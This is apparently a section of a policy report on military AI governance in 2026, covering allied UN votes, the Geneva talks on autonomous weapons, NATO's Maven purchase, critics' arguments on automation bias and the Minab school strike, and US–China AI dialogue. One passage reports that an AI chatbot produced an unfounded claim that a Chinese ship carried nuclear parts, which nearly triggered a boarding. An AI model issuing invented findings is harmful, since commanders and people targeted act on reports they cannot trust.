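Allies responded differently on nuclear weapons. The resolution "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). France voted against it in committee, as Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* records. Britain very probably did too, since it joined France and the United States in requesting a vote and explaining their position. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) found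 that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

France and Britain, the two allies with nuclear weapons, sided with Washington when the General Assembly addressed their own forces. They were not rejecting human control, since in 2022 both had joined the United States in publicly pledging to keep humans in control of actions critical to nuclear decisions. They may have objected to the Assembly making demands about their arsenals, or to the text's opening words, "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons".

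American votes against these texts are also part of a wider pattern. On 29 October 2026 the United States cast the only vote against a resolution on the illegal trade in small arms, which the UN's First Committee adopted by 178 to 1. Japan was one of the sponsors, and the committee had adopted the resolution without a vote every year from 2022 to 2025, according to 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026). A single American "no" at the UN is therefore weak evidence of Washington's view of AI, although the explanation it gave for its vote in 2025 was specifically about AI.

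### The review conference in Geneva

The votes in New York are not binding. Negotiations on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

An expert group with a Dutch chair had been drafting elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons since 2024. By early September 2026, more than 70 states had said the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group reached consensus on the elements before the review conference in November but left open whether the result would be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

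Governments at the UN talks on killer robots disagreed over whether rules should be binding. Seven countries, including Belgium and New Zealand, formally proposed negotiating a binding instrument, and around 100 supported binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. In early October, the United States had proposed spending five years on a non-binding instrument, Excélsior reports. Russia and Israel also opposed binding rules.

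The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a compromise. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Washington got a shorter timetable than it wanted but avoided a commitment to binding rules. It could have blocked the mandate, so it must have found it tolerable, and it can still block a protocol in 2028.

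News reports differ on who was to blame for the weak text. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes it to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on the Guardian's, says Russia dragged out the talks, while the United States declined to support binding rules. The two powers wanted a similar result, but on this account Russia did more to obstruct the meeting.

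LB.ua also reports that Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one. Ukraine's forces depend on drones that must keep working when Russia jams them, so it has as strong a reason as any country to want autonomy. Its position suggests that a government can both use these weapons and regulate them.

### What allies are buying

NATO adopted one of the Pentagon's systems before Hegseth wrote his strategy. In March 2025, NATO's communications agency bought a version of Maven, the American targeting and data platform, from the US company Palantir. NATO said the purchase took six months from setting the requirement and called it one of the fastest in its history. The system serves Allied Command Operations, the headquarters in Belgium that runs NATO's military operations. Its uses include planning, targeting and combining intelligence.

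Buying Maven did not commit NATO to autonomous weapons, because the system makes recommendations and a person makes the decision. NATO's own AI principles, adopted in 2021, closely resemble the Pentagon's 2020 principles. If Hegseth replaces the Pentagon's principles with his narrower definition of "responsible AI", NATO would still have principles that the United States helped to write but no longer uses.

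National governments have combined similar purchases with limits of their own.

| Country | Faster adoption | Stated limit or diplomatic role |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The 2025 Strategic Defence Review calls for a "digital targeting web" by 2027 | A 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets |
| France | The defence ministry set up a military AI agency in 2024 | It rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepts partly autonomous ones |
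| Germany | It has ordered AI-equipped attack drones from two German companies, Helsing and Stark | The 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal weapons entirely outside human control |
| Netherlands | Its defence minister sees urgency in developing AI | It started the summits on military AI and chairs the Geneva expert group |
| Japan | It plans a coastal defence that relies on large numbers of drones | Guidelines from 2025 require closer review of high-risk AI in weapons |
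| South Korea | It wants robots and AI to make up for a shrinking army | It hosted the 2024 summit and helped lead the UN resolution on military AI |
| Australia | It is spending A$1.7 billion on Ghost Shark uncrewed submarines from the US company Anduril | It endorsed the A Coruña declaration |

Britain's plan is the closest to Hegseth's. Its targeting web would connect sensors and weapons across the armed forces, so that a satellite could find a target and a drone, jet or cyber unit could attack it. Like the Pentagon's Agent Network, the web is meant to speed up targeting. The government set aside more than £1 billion for it.

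South Korea is adopting military AI more to make up for a shortage of soldiers than to gain speed. Its armed forces shrank by about a fifth between 2019 and 2025, to roughly 450,000, largely because there are fewer young men to conscript. Robots that patrol fences at night help with the shortage even if they react no faster than soldiers.

Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said in A Coruña that allied governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", in which they want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not. He told Reuters that rapid progress in Russia and China made it more urgent both to develop AI and to keep working on its responsible use. Hegseth also sees a race with adversaries, but he concludes that the Pentagon should remove whatever slows it down.

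The limits in the table are mostly policies, which ministers can change, and several are vague. "Context-appropriate human involvement" is as open to interpretation as the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". So the allies currently differ from the United States less in their written rules than in their votes. The gap between the rules would widen if the update to Directive 3000.09 loosened the American standard.

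### Three groups of countries

Among US partners, Israel has voted most like the United States. It opposed the resolutions on military AI and autonomous weapons and resisted binding rules in Geneva. Poland and the Baltic states may share the American preference for speed, since they border Russia or its ally Belarus and did not endorse the A Coruña declaration. This evidence is weak, however, and none of them voted against either resolution in the votes where the opponents are known.

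Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Australia are adopting military AI quickly while stating limits on its use, but they differ on how firm those limits should be. France was one of 50 countries that on 22 October called it "urgent" to establish human control over the use of force, according to Excélsior. Britain has long argued that the existing law of war is enough and that states need guidance on applying it more than they need a treaty.

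Belgium and New Zealand want binding rules on autonomous weapons soon and co-sponsored the formal proposal in Geneva. The other sponsors, Austria, Ireland, Brazil, Mexico and Panama, are not NATO members. Belgium's position is consistent with hosting the NATO headquarters that uses Maven, because the rules it wants are for autonomous weapons.

### Sharing targets under different rules

Allies have fought together under different weapons laws before. Britain, France and Germany belong to the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, but the United States does not. Article 21 lets members join military operations with countries that use cluster munitions, as long as the members do not use the weapons themselves or request their use when they alone control the choice of munitions. A protocol on autonomous weapons could include a similar clause.

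That solution works because a cluster bomb is a physical object that belongs to one air force. Software and data are harder to keep separate. Suppose an Australian frigate is sailing with the American destroyer in the South China Sea, and its rules require an officer to approve each shot. The ships share a radar picture, so when the destroyer's software classifies the stalled drone as an attacker, that label also appears on the frigate's screens. The Australian officer sees it and approves a missile. The officer has followed the rules, but the judgment that the drone was attacking came from American software that Australia may never have tested.

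Conversely, if the frigate's radar supplies the track that the destroyer's automatic defences use, Australia has contributed to an engagement that no person approved. Its lawyers would want to know beforehand whether that is acceptable. So would its diplomats, because a Chinese commander whose only warning is two missiles is unlikely to distinguish between the two ships' rules.

Model updates also create difficulties for allies. Most American allies have ratified the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a legal review of each new weapon. The United States has not ratified it but carries out such reviews as a matter of policy. Under Hegseth's 30-day target for new models, an ally that takes three months to test a shared model may approve a version that American forces no longer use. The ally must then choose between using software it has not checked and using an older version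 that may handle the same data differently.

Countries in a coalition can already appoint an officer, often called a red card holder, who may stop their forces from taking part in a strike that breaks national rules. This works for a planned raid, when the officer has a file of evidence to read, but it would be much harder at the pace of the first day of the campaign against Iran.

The best-documented warning predates Maven. In June 2015 Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the explosives inside destroyed much of the surrounding district, killing at least 70 civilians. A Dutch commission reported in January 2025 that the Netherlands had depended heavily on American information about the target. The Dutch red card holder, the officer who could veto the strike, could judge it only on what he was shown. AI is not known to have played a part. If AI software recommended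 the target, an officer in his position would have to question both the information and a recommendation whose reasoning he might not be able to inspect.

Allies have also shared AI software. In April 2023 Australia, Britain and the United States flew a joint swarm of drones in southern England that detected and tracked military vehicles. The three countries exchanged AI models and retrained some of them in flight. The trial showed that sharing models is technically possible, but no weapons were fired, so it did not test what happens when one country's rules forbid something another's allow. No ally is publicly known to have rejected a target because American AI had recommended it.

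### Military AI or a wider quarrel

Relations between Washington and its allies have been poor for reasons other than military AI, including tariffs and Trump's demand for Greenland. That tension caused some of the hesitation in A Coruña and probably reduced the number of governments that signed the declaration. If so, the short list of signatories is not a measure of how many governments liked American policy.

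The UN votes are better evidence, because most allies already voted for these texts under Biden, when the United States did too, so a quarrel with Trump is not needed to explain why they did so again. Allies also still vote with Washington when their interests coincide. On 25 November 2026, a different UN committee approved a draft on the governance of non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

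Britain's record also suggests that governments treat each text separately. In February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, Worldcrunch reported. A year later it signed the A Coruña text without the United States. Australia, Japan and South Korea also endorsed that text. In November 2026 all four countries joined a declaration with the United States on protecting sensitive AI technology from unauthorised transfer or misuse, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026).

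No ally is known to have withheld its radar data, refused a software update or left a joint programme over American military AI, though one that objected strongly could do any of these.

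## What arms control and humanitarian critics say, and the replies

Critics of faster adoption of military AI want different things. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition it helped found, want a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has asked states since 2021 to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and to restrict the rest. Other critics would keep Directive 3000.09 and make the Pentagon follow it. But their complaints overlap, and they draw much of their evidence from the American campaign against Iran.

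### Approving a strike without judging it

A person can approve every strike and still decide very little. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, an article for the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, Klare (2026) explains how this could happen with Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting platform. Maven combines radar, satellite, drone and communications data on one screen. It ranks targets and suggests a unit and weapon to attack each one, and an officer can accept the plan with a click. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, told The National that approval could become "a mere formality".

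Experiments support the concern about automation bias. In 1999 the psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft, some with a computer that monitored the instruments. When the computer failed to report a problem, its users noticed it 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students working without the computer. Users also often followed the computer's wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

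If ten out of 1,000 recommended targets are wrong, reviewers who catch 97 per cent of errors will usually miss none, but reviewers who catch 59 per cent will miss about four. Officers are better trained than students, so the real difference may be smaller.

A short training course could make officers trust AI too much, if they behave like the participants in an experiment published in 2024. Michael Horowitz, who had led the 2023 revision of the directive, and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly wary of it. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

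The time spent on each target is harder to measure, because it depends on how many people share the work. If 50 officers did nothing else for 12 hours, they could spend 36 minutes on each of the 1,000 targets struck on the first day of the Iran war. Ten officers could spend about seven minutes on each. The Pentagon has published neither the number of reviewers nor the time they took. The best-known figure comes from an Israeli intelligence officer, who told +972 Magazine in 2024 that he spent 20 seconds on each target an AI system proposed in Gaza. Israel's military said its analysts examine targets independently.

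Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, replies that AI helps commanders "cut through the noise and make smarter decisions". He also says that people keep the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. He has a good point about the noise. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says Maven replaced eight or nine systems, and an analyst who no longer has to switch between them could spend the time looking at the target, unless commanders use that time to attack more targets.

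Defenders also point out that commanders stay legally responsible. Annett and Giordano want military doctrine to say so explicitly for decisions that AI influences. But Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, explains that nobody is criminally liable for a wartime mistake unless someone acted wilfully, and that neither American nor international law gives victims a remedy for accidental harm. She wants a way to compensate them, partly because it would give governments a reason to prevent future mistakes.

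### Shorter reviews and civilian deaths

Critics also argue that more civilians will die if the Pentagon shortens testing and legal review. AI can fail in ways that a quick test would miss. Crootof describes a trial by the Pentagon's research agency in which eight Marines fooled software trained to recognize Marines. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box and one pretended to be a fir tree. The software would have looked reliable if the test had only had them walk past the camera.

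Legal review can also become superficial. Claude, running inside Maven, drafted a legal justification for each strike in Iran, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). A hurried lawyer could check the machine's argument instead of forming an independent opinion.

Critics most often cite the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab on 28 February, the first day of the war. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, while Iranian state media reported 182, and most of the dead were children. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent. The Pentagon had not published them by 23 October, when EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) appeared, so most of what outsiders know comes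 from unnamed officials. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, retold in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*.

| Stage | What reportedly happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence record | The main database still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard site. Analysts noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a separate system. | Unnamed officials; commercial satellite images confirm the changes |
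| Preparation | The order for an overwhelming first attack left less time to finalise targets. | Unnamed officials |
| Warnings | Staff bypassed repeated alerts to check old intelligence again. | Three unnamed sources |
| Recommendation | Maven proposed the site as a first-day target. | Unnamed officials; Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence its software was at fault |
| Civilian-harm review | No specialist examined the site. The rules did not require one to. | Unnamed officials |
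| Final decision | A person approved the strike. | Cooper's general statement about human authority, and the belief of David Petraeus, a retired general |

People, not AI, caused the original error by failing to correct the record for years before the war. Military Times reports that former military officials told Semafor humans were to blame. However, AI may have made the error easier to miss. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, although Palantir says identifying such faults was not its job. NDTV writes that the Pentagon "knows" overreliance on AI was behind the strike, but the officials reportedly claimed only that some personnel relied on it too much. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues more carefully that AI can amplify existing failures without making a new mistake.

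The evidence about haste is stronger. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says CNN's three sources told it that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike. The warnings were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform, so if the sources are right, people overrode the software's warnings. Laurie Blank, a Pentagon lawyer under Biden, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets in a war the United States chose to start is different from making a quick decision under attack.

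Unnamed officials have said haste contributed to the deaths, but no public finding has attributed them to AI. Amnesty International USA complained that the government had given no further information about AI's role in choosing the target. It added that Anthropic's chief executive had told Bloomberg he did not know whether or how the company's software was used to select targets in Iran. In The New Arab, Nicole Widdersheim of Human Rights Watch called for a "thorough and transparent investigation" and said anything less would be a whitewash.

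The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed war crimes at Minab and at Lamerd, where a second strike killed 22 people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said the United States had not done "everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". The report isn't binding. Its reasoning about Minab doesn't depend on AI, because a commander has the same duty to verify a target whether an analyst or a program proposed it. AI is not known to have played a part at Lamerd.

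### Older strikes in Syria and Somalia

A 2019 strike in Syria offers a clearer link between AI and civilian deaths. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes the strike, drawing on a new book by the journalist Katrina Manson. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor told NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is accurate, people misjudged who was in a vehicle that Maven had correctly detected.

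Shabibi also compared American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a blog summary, gives the figures:

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

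Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. With so few strikes, the rise from one in seven to one in five could easily be chance. Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in part of Somalia shortly before Maven arrived, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The figures therefore can't show that Maven made strikes more dangerous, but Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced civilian harm, is sound.

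### Could AI spare civilians?

The best reply is that people working slowly also kill civilians by mistake. The Minab school was mislabeled for years, including a period when the Pentagon had many more civilian-protection staff than it does now. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to look at a newer image, and the automatic checks that targeting experts suggested to Bloomberg could do that for every target. After the strike, Palantir reportedly changed its software to review the underlying intelligence again and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed.

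It is unclear whether AI already makes strikes more precise. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, notes that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested. In Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Military Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Newer versions may well do better, and the comparison does not cover analysts working with Maven's help, which is how the Pentagon says it uses the system.

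Crootof argues that taking care to protect civilians need not make a force less effective. She cites experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents and found that misidentification caused half the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. As special operations missions harmed fewer civilians, more of the missions succeeded. Better intelligence could explain both trends, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that protecting civilians makes a force less likely to win. Under Biden, before Hegseth's cuts, the Pentagon had hired about 166 people to work on civilian protection.

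### Software outside the weapons rules

Directive 3000.09 offered little protection at Minab because it appears not to cover decision-support software. Maven only recommended the site, and the missiles were semi-autonomous at most because they flew to coordinates that people had chosen. The Pentagon could therefore have followed its strictest rules on autonomous weapons and still hit the school.

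Even weapons can be hard to classify. A 2021 UN report described how Turkish Kargu-2 drones may have attacked convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts called the drone fully autonomous, but its manufacturer disputed this. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with drones whose operators picked the final targets, although each drone could continue by itself if it lost the signal. Just Security discusses both as cases where a weapon's category depends partly on how a military uses it, as with Anduril's Altius drone.

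Just Security wants the Pentagon to update the directive's definitions rather than start again. It argues that contractors will describe a product in whatever terms win the sale, which leaves soldiers unsure what it does. Militaries and companies could also agree more easily on lasting development standards if they used the same terms. On this view, Hegseth would have reason to want clear rules because they help the Pentagon field weapons.

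A defender of the current scope could reply that almost all military software, even weather forecasting software, influences strikes, and that senior officials cannot approve it all. That is a fair objection to a very broad rule, but a narrower rule could cover only software that names or ranks targets. Maven would then need approval, while software that forecasts the weather or orders spare parts would not.

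The Pentagon can also answer that the law of war applies to every attack, whatever software helped plan it. But that law does not set a minimum accuracy for targeting software or require a panel of senior officials to approve it before use. The cancelled framework had at least required realistic tests for high-impact uses.

### Policies that a president can cancel

EPIC, an American privacy group, objects that Trump cancelled that framework without putting a comparable one in NSPM-11. It also criticizes the memorandum for referring to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", since these protections also cover many noncitizens. The cancellation supports a wider complaint that people cannot rely on safeguards a president can remove with a signature. Critics disagree about what should replace such safeguards.

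| Remedy | Who supports it | How a government could undo it | Would it cover Maven? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A treaty on autonomous weapons | The ICRC, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots | Withdraw from the treaty | Probably not |
| An act of Congress | The Senate Armed Services Committee, in its 2027 defence bill | Pass another law | Partly, because the draft also deals with military AI |
| A clearer version of Directive 3000.09 | Just Security | Issue a new directive | Only if the update extended to decision support |
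| Stronger civilian-protection policy and better-designed targeting | Crootof | Change the policy or cut the staff | Yes |

One reason the treaty's supporters focus on autonomous weapons is human dignity. Human Rights Watch argued in a 2025 report that such weapons threaten it because a machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes. Stop Killer Robots uses the term "digital dehumanisation" for reducing a person to data that a machine then acts on. Better sensors would not answer this objection, which has little to do with accuracy. But the proposed treaty would probably not have applied to the Minab strike, because people chose the target.

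A treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and it might not last, because a later president could try to leave without asking Congress, as Trump did with a nuclear missile treaty in 2019. The UN had hoped for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, but governments are still discussing what form any rules should take.

Opponents of a treaty most often reply that adversaries will not wait. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that Ukrainian intelligence calls autonomous and that can reportedly choose and attack targets without an operator. Russia also opposes binding rules. Even if it signed a treaty, inspectors would struggle to catch it cheating, because the difference between a permitted drone and a banned one may be a software setting.

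This is a strong argument against a total ban on autonomous weapons, but the ICRC proposes narrower limits. It would allow missile defences like the destroyer's, where machine speed is most valuable, provided they attack military objects for a limited time under human supervision. Its proposed rule against weapons that target people would be harder for armed forces to accept, since an army under attack from a rival's autonomous drones would want to respond with its own. But the duty to spare civilians still applies when an enemy ignores it.

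The argument about adversaries works less well against an American law. Congress could require the Pentagon to test targeting software, record why it chose each target and report failures, all without Russia's agreement. Some rules might cause delay, but records would help engineers find faults. The main obstacle is Congress. Liang notes that members of both parties proposed in 2023 to ban AI from launching nuclear weapons. The ban has still not become law, even though the Biden and Trump administrations have said that people should make that decision.

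## US–China talks on military AI, 2024 to November 2026

US law cannot control China's military software, but talks with Beijing might change it. In November 2024, American and Chinese leaders agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". Neither understanding is a treaty or gives either side a way to check what the other does.

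### Geneva and Lima

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, apparently for the only round under Biden. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led a group that included science, planning, internet and industry officials. China's announcement listed no one from its defence ministry.

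In Geneva, the American delegation raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese delegation objected to US restrictions on Chinese technology companies. They issued no joint statement. Less than two weeks earlier, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, had urged China and Russia to match the American, British and French pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. China did not make that pledge at the talks.

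Xi accepted part of that pledge six months later. In Lima on 16 November 2024, he and Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting, so neither could easily deny it.

The Lima statement is narrower than the American pledge of 2022, because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons and not the warnings that inform it. It probably changed neither government's plans, since neither was known to want a machine that could launch nuclear weapons. It mattered because China's leader and an American president had jointly accepted a limit on military AI that later negotiators could extend.

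### Contact under Trump before September 2026

Little is publicly known about the talks over the next 22 months. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, China's account of the meeting listed AI among several areas where the two countries could cooperate. Hegseth met China's defence minister, Dong Jun, in Malaysia at about the same time and then announced that the two militaries would set up channels to calm disputes. AI is not known to have been on their agenda.

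Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. His meetings with Xi in May and September produced agreements that included better communication on AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The article does not separate the results of the two meetings. Officials may also have held talks that they did not announce.

There is no clear evidence that Trump reaffirmed the Lima statement with Xi. His officials have said that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but as American policy, not as a promise to China. Trump had an obvious opportunity to reaffirm the statement on 19 November 2026, when he, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration in Shenzhen, China. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, according to The Korea Times'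 *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The full text, which the Greek news site Newsbomb published, mentions neither AI nor human control.

Trump is not known to have withdrawn from the Lima statement either, so diplomats can still cite it. But Chinese planners have less reason to rely on it now that Biden has left office, especially since the United States voted in 2025 against a UN resolution on human control of nuclear command.

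### Two accounts of the Washington summit

Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng on 20 September 2026 at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York. The Americans proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Xi visited the White House later that week, and each government then published its own account. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the main passages, and War on the Rocks quotes the Chinese line on human control.

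| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China "Super Intelligence" Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | The same |
| Human control | Nothing in the passage on AI | AI "must be kept under human control" |

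The White House also claimed that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term for AI, but the Chinese text kept the old one. The discrepancy is harmless in itself, but it shows that the two governments could record different agreements from the same meeting.

The difference over human control is more important. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. Xi told him that AI development must always remain under human control and serve people's well-being. Xi was talking about AI in general, so a listener could take his remark to cover weapons or only chatbots.

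The talks had also moved from diplomats to trade negotiators. China's commerce ministry described the September exchange as the "first dialogue on AI" under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The Geneva talks evidently did not count because they took place under a different arrangement. Bessent and He have the advantage of meeting often and reporting to their leaders. But neither commands military forces, and a dispute over tariffs or chips could also stop their talks on AI.

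The armed forces are not known to take part in the AI dialogue. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) describes the separate talks they hold. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and other officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to review the rules for safe encounters between their ships and aircraft. The article does not mention AI in describing either meeting, although these officers would have to deal with the incident if a destroyer shot down a Chinese drone.

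### The false report about a Chinese ship

Two days before Bessent and He met, CNN published details of the spring incident in which a false AI-generated report nearly led to a clash with China. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese blog article, recounts the incident from CNN's report. During the campaign against Iran, an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces gathered to board the ship. At the last moment, a senior analyst reread the report and found it had no basis, and commanders called off the operation.

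CNN had four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said they did not know about the incident. The Huxiu article cites the close dates to suggest that CNN's story pushed the two governments into creating the incident channel. That is possible, but a meeting at that level usually takes more than two days to arrange, and neither government has linked the story to the channel.

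The incident is a good test of any promise to keep people involved. A person asked the chatbot for the analysis, and officers prepared the raid. If a senior analyst had not checked the evidence, American troops might have boarded a Chinese ship because of an invented report, even though people would have made every decision. It is not clear whether that check was required or the analyst just happened to look.

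### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent described their understanding in three ways on CNBC. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

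The account from China's state news agency, Xinhua, is more general and does not mention military operations. Xinhua reported that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control" (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

Trump was even vaguer. He announced "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). In the quoted remarks, he did not mention weapons or say who would write the regulations.

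VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, found that no written statement released after the talks contained the military understanding. The United States had not published its own account of the meeting by 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Bessent is a good witness because he sat beside Trump at the start of the meeting and leads the AI dialogue for the United States. But he had a reason to make the result sound substantial, since he called it one of the main achievements of the trip. The three accounts are compatible. Xi may have repeated his general line about human control, which Bessent then described in military terms, or the leaders may have discussed weapons directly and Beijing left that out of its account.

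Either way, the understanding is weaker than the Lima statement, which both governments published in nearly the same words. Chinese officers are more likely to follow Beijing's account of a meeting than an interview on American television.

### Which decisions the words would cover

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained which operations are "major" or what a person would have to do. The Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from Centrum.cz, asks whether approving a whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each strike. The answer depends partly on which of Bessent's sentences one uses.

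| Case | "Any military decisions" | "No major military operation" launched without a human |
|---|---|---|
| A president orders an air campaign that AI helped to plan | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| An officer approves fifty recommended targets in a few minutes | Satisfied, unless "involved" means checking them | Satisfied once someone has ordered the campaign |
| A destroyer's defences, set to automatic, shoot down a drone | Broken, unless switching them on counts as involvement | Probably not covered, because one shot is not a major operation |
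| A commander launches a swarm that chooses its own tanks | Broken, unless the launch counts as involvement | Satisfied by the launch, if the attack is large enough to be covered |
| Software warns a president of a nuclear attack | Unclear, because a warning is not a decision | Satisfied if the president decides how to respond |

Taken literally, the first version would be stricter than Directive 3000.09, which does not require a person to approve each engagement. Such a rule could forbid the automatic missile defences that both navies need against a missile 25 seconds away. Neither government would likely accept that, so Bessent probably meant the narrower version. The Pentagon already meets the narrower version, so it could field the swarms it wants and open its Autonomous Warfare Command as planned.

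The word "major" causes a deeper problem, because an operation may look minor to the side that starts it and major to the side it hits. When the destroyer shot down the falling drone, no American had launched an operation of any size, and the frigate's two missiles were a reply by a single ship. A flash war would probably begin with actions like these, which are too small for the understanding to cover, and the fighting would have started before anyone called them major.

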